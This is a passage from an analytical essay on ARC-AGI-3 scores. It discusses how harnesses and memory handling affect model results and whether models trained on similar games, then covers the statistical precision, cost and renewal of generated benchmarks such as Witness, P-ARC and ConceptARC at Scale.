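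With reasoning switched off, the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of the gain at that setting presumably came from compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses. OpenAI's July experiment doesn't separate the effects of compaction and preserved reasoning either, since its published scores are for both together.

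The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and the model still has to discover the rules and plan every move. Human players also remember their earlier thinking, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human tests. The Standard harness measures a more specific ability, how well a model can play when it must write down everything it will need later.

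Claude Fable 5.2 currently does this best, and Gemini 4 Argon loses almost half its score without the adapter. Model rankings on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depend on which column one reads. Even the Standard scores are high compared with human scores. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, while Astra scored 62.7% on harder games.

### Systems prepared for the games

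*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting that could make a score misleading. Task-specific overfitting means building or training a system with knowledge of the games it will be tested on. The Foundation therefore keeps scores on the 25 public games off its official leaderboard. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many generated lookalikes or by writing suitable strategies into its harness. Such a system could do well on hidden games, but part of the credit would belong to the people who prepared it.

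In the summer of 2025, a preview contest with three public and three hidden games showed how well a search built for the format could do. The winner, StochasticGoose from the AI company Tufa Labs, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture and focused on those. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the positions it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both relied on chance, so they could succeed on a hidden game without learning its rules.

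Before the launch, the Foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model use Python code to look up its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score on BP35 stayed at 0%.

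The Foundation concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. The example doesn't really support this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness apparently worked on one unseen game and failed on another. A better reading is that Opus 4.6 could already handle some games if it had access to its own history, and could not handle others with or without it.

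The Duke team's later work fits this reading. Its PRO-LONG harness records every grid, move and result in a log that the model can search with code. Fox and colleagues compared it with an ordinary coding agent that could write its own notes but had no log. With GPT-5.5 on the public games, the log raised the average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The model needed to run code to get the full benefit. It scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% with a text-search tool, and 38.3% once Python was added.

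In M0R0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game without being instructed to and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

With Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 moves per game, PRO-LONG scored 94.6%. The score rose to 97.4% when Fox and colleagues repeated some games and kept the better attempt. A zero on any of the 25 games would have limited the average to 96%, so the higher score implies that Fable 5 made some progress on BP35, a game on which Opus 4.6, a weaker model, had made none with a similar harness.

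Schema, another harness, gives the model more direction by requiring it to write a function that predicts the next grid and test the function against the moves it has recorded. The model can then use the function to search for a winning sequence without making moves in the game. Schema allowed up to 3,000 moves per game and reached 99.0% on the public games by keeping the better of up to two attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When Fox and colleagues rescored its runs with a limit of 500 moves, it scored 84.4%, slightly above PRO-LONG's 82.1%.

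Schema's announcement, which westurner quotes, also reports a score of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had scored only 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's two settings. So by the summer, existing models could play nearly all the public games well if a harness provided a method and the tools to carry it out.

None of this shows that Schema would score 99% on the hidden games. The public games are easier, and Schema's developers could study them. Fable 5 may also have encountered the public games in training, since it came out after ARC-AGI-3. By the spring, people and programs had played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times.

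ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* says that ARC Prize does not check such scores. It lists three other systems at 99% or more on the public set. It also lists a score of 95.3% for a harness into which ARC Prize deliberately put as much human knowledge as it could. More general-purpose software scored lower. OpenClaw, with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% in May. Continual Harness, which had earlier played Pokémon without hand-made tools according to sethkarten's *Continual Harness*, scored 20.5% in June. Differences between the underlying models may explain some of this gap.

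It isn't always clear which harnesses count as general. Symbolica's harness, which scored 36% on the public games within a day of the launch, divided the work among subagents that explore, form theories, test them and solve levels. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv passed on the company's view that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific and pointed to the prompts. PRO-LONG is easier to defend as general. Its log would suit any long game, and it also roughly doubled scores in the dungeon game NetHack when the model could keep the log between attempts.

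### The offline competition

Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Entries ran offline on the fully private games, which, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, only a very limited number of partners receive. Leaked games are therefore unlikely to explain the score.

The best description of Tufa Labs' method is of an earlier version, The Duck, which won an interim prize in June. According to ARC Prize, it ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, in a live Python session. The software turned the game state into Python variables. The model reasoned about them, ran code, made a move, looked at the result and repeated the process. The model could view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on part of it.

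The Duck deleted the oldest messages so that it could play indefinitely, and kept only its instructions and the recent history. OpenAI had blamed much the same practice for Sol's low score. But variables in a live Python session can outlast the messages that created them, so the model may have had another form of memory.

Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse and that its gains came from better base models and the use of pictures. The third-place entry supports this, since its best run had all of its added components switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones, which is some independent evidence that the two sets differ.

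Faisal gives the final score but not the final method, so it is unclear how much Tufa Labs changed its method between June and November. The winning code is public, as ARC Prize's rules require, and should show whether the model received extra training. No team claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### Did anyone train on imitation games?

There is no public evidence that Tufa Labs trained on generated imitations of the games. ARC Prize's description of The Duck mentions no such training. The makers of Qwen may have trained it on similar games, but it would be hard for anyone outside the company, including Tufa Labs, to find out.

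The evidence for the commercial models is indirect. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, twenty times Opus 4.8's score in June, and Anthropic did not explain the improvement. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The company could have paid people to label reasoning about similar puzzles, or used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploring and for discovering rules. ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning.

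Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on games of the same genre would produce this pattern, but noted that the Witness results cannot be used to determine what Anthropic used in training.

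Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty and that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. This is a fair answer to the two individual puzzles, but it doesn't explain the difference in overall improvement between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness. Ning stood by that difference while agreeing that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. The difference is suggestive, but benchmarks with different scoring can rise at different rates even if nobody has trained for either.

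GPT-6 Astra, the model with the most striking result, lacks even this kind of comparison. Running it on Witness would be an inexpensive first step.

### What a near-perfect score implies

Astra scored 99.9%, so it must have finished every level of every game, unless some hidden games have far more levels than the public ones. In a game with ten levels, the last level has 10/55 of the weight, so missing it in one of the 55 semi-private games would have lowered the total by 0.3 points, more than the 0.1 points Astra lost.

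Better memory handling can explain only part of the rise since March. It raised Astra's score by 37 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by about 48, so a low Standard score doesn't always mean that a model can't play the games. But Standard scores also rose, from 1.5% in June to 81.2% in the December results, apparently with the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction, scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones with the same kind of help.

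Recordings of the spring models also show mistakes that a longer memory would not obviously have prevented. In CD82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotates a container and another pours or dips paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. In KA59, it finished the first level while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character, and it kept doing so in the second level, where this didn't work. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the old arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7's mistake in AR25 does look like forgetting. It discovered the second level's new mechanism at step 227, then moved on to invented rules.

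Another possibility is that the hidden games were too similar to games Astra had practiced, which would also reduce the number of moves it needed. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level.

Some of Astra's advantage probably comes from planning rather than from knowing the rules in advance. Among the people Liu and colleagues recorded, about 37% of moves served at least partly to learn something. Cutting all of these would save less than Astra did, although people also waste moves when they act on a wrong idea. RHAE does not count thinking, and Astra could deliberate over every move at a cost of about $315 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses, and they earned the bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took.

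The Foundation already has figures that could help separate planning from prior knowledge. For each game, it estimates the fewest moves that someone who already understands the rules would need. On levels that introduce a new mechanism, a player who has to discover it should need more moves. If Astra regularly came close to the minimum on those levels, it must have guessed the mechanisms in advance.

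Astra's notes would provide another check. In Liu and colleagues' study of the public games, AI agents recognized 7% to 11% of the mechanisms before triggering them. If the notes showed a much higher share for Astra on the hidden games, that would suggest it had practised on something similar.

The replays ARC Prize describes look more like learning during play. In S5I5, Astra invented a compact notation for the parts of the game, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stood for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. For TU93, a maze with guards, ARC Prize gave Astra the PRO-LONG harness. Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the board. Astra would have had little need to build up its model in stages if it had learned the game in training.

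These examples all come from public games, so they show how Astra works but not how unfamiliar the hidden games were to it. A system that had practised on a million imitation games might also have learned to write a good notation and add rules one at a time. That skill would be real, and the system would still have to find out which rules apply in each new game, but it would have had much more experience than its move count reflects.

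On balance, the scores are good evidence that the best models can now work out the rules and goals of games they have not played, at least within this format. Several models from different companies do it, and an offline system does it fairly well on the fully private games. Results elsewhere make it less likely that the improvement is limited to games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore in that year's mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It is still unknown how much earlier practice the models needed to become good at unfamiliar games, which matters as much as the score under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

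### From games to invention

ARC Prize does not present Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it. It concedes that the games have a narrow format. The same move always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that the software can check. Real problems are often less predictable, and it may not be obvious when someone has solved them.

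ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to address what Faisal calls the "invention gap". Its tasks are meant to require a system to create new ideas, not just apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. It has not explained how it would score an invention. A game of ARC-AGI-3 ends when the player reaches a winning position, but scoring new ideas requires a way to recognize good answers that the test's designers did not think of.

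## What generated tests offer that small hand-written tests lack

ARC-AGI-3 took 17 developers and 486 testers to make. Six months after its launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark's semi-private games. A program could make replacement tasks in an afternoon. It could also make thousands of them, which would give more precise scores, and let users set the tasks' difficulty and the skills they require. Chollet's objection to generators is only about novelty, so it doesn't apply to these advantages.

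### How precise is a score?

A system's score on a 120-task test depends partly on which tasks the test happens to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a test as a random sample from a much larger supply of possible tasks. The uncertainty in a score is how far it typically falls from the score the system would get on the whole supply.

Suppose a system would solve a share p of the whole supply. Each task in the test then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise. The variance of this result (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the number solved out of n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

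√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system can solve half of the tasks a test could draw from, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, 4.6 with 120 and 0.5 with 10,000. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 50% on 120 tasks is consistent with a true value between about 41% and 59%.

The standard error shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, but it still matters there. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6%, with standard errors of 2.7 and 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 3.3²), or about 4.3 points, so the 5.8-point gap could well be due to chance.

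Small tests can be made somewhat more precise without new tasks. Miller recommends comparing two models task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference would fall to about 3.0 points, and the gap would be just short of the usual 95% standard. Testers can also run each model several times. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, four runs cut the error on 100 tasks from 5 points to 3.5. Further runs could not reduce it below 2.9, because they average out randomness in the model's answers, but only more tasks can average out randomness in the choice of tasks.

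### Ten thousand examples are not ten thousand tasks

The formula assumes that results are independent, but results on examples of the same rule are not. A system will solve most examples of the recolouring rule if it has understood the rule, and fail most of them otherwise.

Let r be the correlation between a system's results on two examples of the same rule, and let m be the number of examples per rule. The m results have a variance of p(1 − p) each, and every one of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another r × p(1 − p). The total is m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Compared with independent tasks, the variance is therefore larger by the factor

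1 + (m − 1)r

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

If a test has 400 rules, as many as RE-ARC, with 25 examples each, and results on examples of the same rule have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.8 = 20.2. The 10,000 examples then give about as much precision as 495 independent tasks. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all the examples were independent.

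The value of 0.8 for r is an assumption, and the available evidence suggests a lower one. *ConceptARC at Scale* gives ten test inputs for each of its 1,600 tasks. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of all inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%. If r were 1, it would solve either all ten inputs or none in each task, and both figures would be 63.5%. If r were 0 and the tasks were equally hard, it would solve all ten in about 1% of tasks. A simple model in which each task has its own success rate fits the published figures when r is roughly 0.4. Miller's figures for MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each given in ten languages, imply an r of about 0.28.

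| Test | Examples | Worth in independent tasks if r = 0.4 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 rules, 1 example each | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 400 rules, 25 examples each | 10,000 | 943 | 495 |
| 400 rules, 1,000 examples each | 400,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 10,000 rules, 1 example each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A test with 400 rules can never give more precision than 400/r independent tasks, however many examples a generator makes. An example generator therefore adds some precision, but reducing the error to half a point takes thousands of rules. Even the last row is optimistic, because rules from one task generator share building blocks, and a system may fail every rule that uses a particular block. Nishat and colleagues similarly warn that a high total can come from repeated success on a few generators.

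### What it costs to replace a test

*ARC-AGI-3* gives the participation fee for human testers as $115 to $140 per session. If each of the 486 participants came once, the fees totalled between $56,000 and $68,000. That assumption looks reasonable, because the 2,893 recorded attempts average about six per person, fewer than the roughly nine games in an average session. The $5 bonus for each finished game added at most $14,500. The fees come to $410 to $500 for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark, not counting the cost of the developers or the testing centre.

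By comparison, an example from one of Hodel's generators costs practically nothing, since the median generator and its verifier produce 3.6 million an hour. But these examples don't need human testing only because people have already solved the original tasks. If a program invented new rules, nobody would have to write them, but someone would still have to test whether people can solve the resulting tasks.

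ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000, more than five times as much as the fees. Time is a greater problem than money. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted 11 months, until Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months, though the Foundation had spent at least eight months making it, having released the first games in July 2025.

Generated tests can be renewed immediately. *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for models that read images, builds every problem from a specification and a seed, the number that starts the random draws. If the problems from one seed end up in training data, testers can switch to another seed. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides questions in stories, argues that nothing in such a test has to stay secret because none of it is fixed.

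Testing with a new seed prevents a system from relying on memorized answers, but the system may still have practised on puzzles that the same generator made from a million other seeds. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) presents 50 generators, for logic, planning, games and other subjects, built specifically to train models.

They also found subtle errors in generated problems and their scoring, both in their own collection and in others. The reviewers of *ConceptARC at Scale* found and corrected faults in 6.2% of its tasks, or about 100.

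### Finding out why a system fails

A large test can measure skills separately, while a small one has too few tasks to do so. The original ConceptARC has 30 test inputs per concept, from ten tasks. At a correlation of 0.4 between inputs from the same task, these give as much information as about 17 independent inputs, and the standard error is about 12 points. The generated version has 1,000 inputs per concept, from 100 tasks, which lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on tasks about centres and 33% on tasks about counting, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

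The counting score may still be misleading. The generator usually displays a count as coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid, and the researchers suspect that this format, rather than counting itself, caused some of the difficulty. If all the tasks for a concept share a quirk, adding more of them makes the score more precise but not a better measure of the concept.

Generators also let researchers control how much experience a system gets, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. The same researchers trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, on their 1,600 tasks. It solved 17.6% of new inputs with three examples per task and 77.4% with 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the much larger language models, but those models had seen only three examples per task.

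Some kinds of diagnosis work equally well with hand-written tests. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, wrote 70 text games by hand and kept 49 of them private. As in ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the rules and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games. It won 69 when given the rules, so its main difficulty was finding them rather than applying them. The researchers also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people need. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Much of that failure may have come from the 64-by-64 grids, or from the harness that discarded its reasoning.

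### Rules by hand, examples by program

People can write a benchmark's rules and programs can generate its examples, as in P-ARC, the set of 50 tasks by Beger and colleagues. For each task, someone other than its author inspected at least 50 generated examples to check that they followed the intended rule.

The generators allow five checks of whether a model has understood a rule. The model has to write a program for it, tell correct examples from faulty ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models from around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all five checks on only 1% to 8% of P-ARC's tasks. Writing the program was the hardest check, with success rates between 6% and 25%.

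These totals sound worse than they are, because a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five only a third of the time, and most of the models ran at low effort. The repeated sampling is more informative. Beger and colleagues took 20 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and drew ten new sets of questions for each. The model failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks. Some of these failures might also have occurred if the same questions had been repeated, but a test with one input per task would have missed them all.

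People wrote new rules for P-ARC, and its generators can supply unlimited examples of each. If results on examples of the same rule have a correlation of 0.4, though, 50 rules can't give more precision than 125 independent tasks, however many examples are used. P-ARC's rules are now public, but the Foundation could use the same method with private rules and draw fresh examples for every test. Stored answers would be useless, although a leaked example could still reveal its rule.

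### Games written by models

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 two-player games, each with a rulebook and code, for $1,162. Software discarded games that crashed, never ended or lacked a beatable opponent, leaving 126 at a cost of about $9 each. The models being tested received the rules and played against programs that had learned each game through self-play.

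o1 won only 36% of its matches in games it had written itself, and models without reasoning won 7% to 9%. These are old models, but the result supports the point that making a task can be much easier than solving it. So a test-maker doesn't necessarily need a model stronger than the ones it tests.

The rules are new in that nobody had written down these particular games, but many of the games resemble familiar ones, such as a version of rock-paper-scissors with spells. The filters also made the collection less varied. Number games rose from 20% to 37% of the total and combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because number games are easier to program correctly.

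*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used both a model and people to make its games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. A person played each version and described what to fix, and the model revised it, typically four or five times. Each game took about half an hour to make. The best of seven models tested reached 8.5% of the median human score in two-minute sessions. Ninety of the games are private.

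Human screening made these private games playable, but they are still new versions of known games, which ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid. Participants rated the copies' mechanics as very similar to those of the originals (86 on a scale of 0 to 100), and the models received a description of each game. People can propose new mechanics through the same interface, which would add some novelty, but the reported scores are for the 100 adaptations.

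### Witness and its generated rules

The generated games closest to ARC-AGI-3 are in *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark Ning had earlier used to compare Opus 5 with other models. The player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths the hidden rules allow.

To make a game, a language model writes two separate programs for a rule described in words. Software compares the programs on every possible path across some test boards and rejects the rule if they still disagree after several corrections. It also compares the rule with an archive of earlier ones to check that it is distinct. Filters then drop levels that random play could solve or that have too many solutions; they rejected 97% of candidate levels. Finally, a language model plays the finished game without knowing the rule. Team members who had not seen the rules also completed every level of the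 test games.

The test has 17 private games with 20 levels each. Ning and colleagues ran 18 models five times per game, and none completed more than 24% of the levels. For the main score, they apply ARC-AGI-3's RHAE to the first five levels of each game. Claude Fable 5 scored 36.4, Opus 5 30.6 and GPT-6 Astra 27.6. (Ning's earlier figure of 43.4 for Opus 5 presumably comes from another version of the test.)

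Witness provides an outside comparison for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result. With the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, Astra scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on the first five levels and slightly higher over all twenty. Astra may have been more familiar with games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but the harnesses also differ, and Witness scores depend heavily on the harness. A harness that let Opus 5 run code raised its Witness score to 68.1.

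A generated test can have many levels and still be imprecise. The five runs of 340 levels cover only 17 games, and the published error margins reflect variation between repeated runs, not the choice of games.

The rules are new compared with the archive, and the public validation games are split into those that combine practised rules in new ways and those whose rules have entirely new parts. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the rules are new compared with a commercial model's training data. Every game is also about drawing a path, so the kind of problem stays the same.

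They also measured how much practice on related games helps. After training on 22 public games that share none of the test's rules, the open model Qwen3.8-27B improved from 2.1 to 5.4 on the private games. It also gained an average of about four points on four outside tests, such as deciphering invented codes, so it had learned something that applies beyond this format. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but a developer with access to the pipeline could train on thousands of games instead of 22, and nobody has published a test of that.

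### Keeping the generator secret

The obvious defence is to hide the generator as well as its output. Developers could no longer run it for practice, and the test-maker could use new tasks every time, so a stored copy of old tasks would lose most of its value. Witness comes close, with private games that can be replaced, but it describes its pipeline in detail and does not rely on keeping it secret. No published benchmark seems to have a secret generator yet.

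Such a generator would keep producing new examples, but its rules would become more predictable with use. Suppose it chains three of 160 building blocks at random, as in the earlier calculation. After 100 tasks, the chance that a given block has never appeared is (159/160)³⁰⁰, or about 15%. After 500 tasks, it is less than 1 in 10,000. A company that received those tasks would still have to work out the blocks from the grids, but it could then build an equivalent generator to practise on.

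Theft of a secret generator would also do more damage than theft of 120 hand-written tasks, because the thief could produce every task the generator will ever make. The Foundation could reduce both risks by using the generator only in its offline competition, but it would then have to test commercial models some other way.
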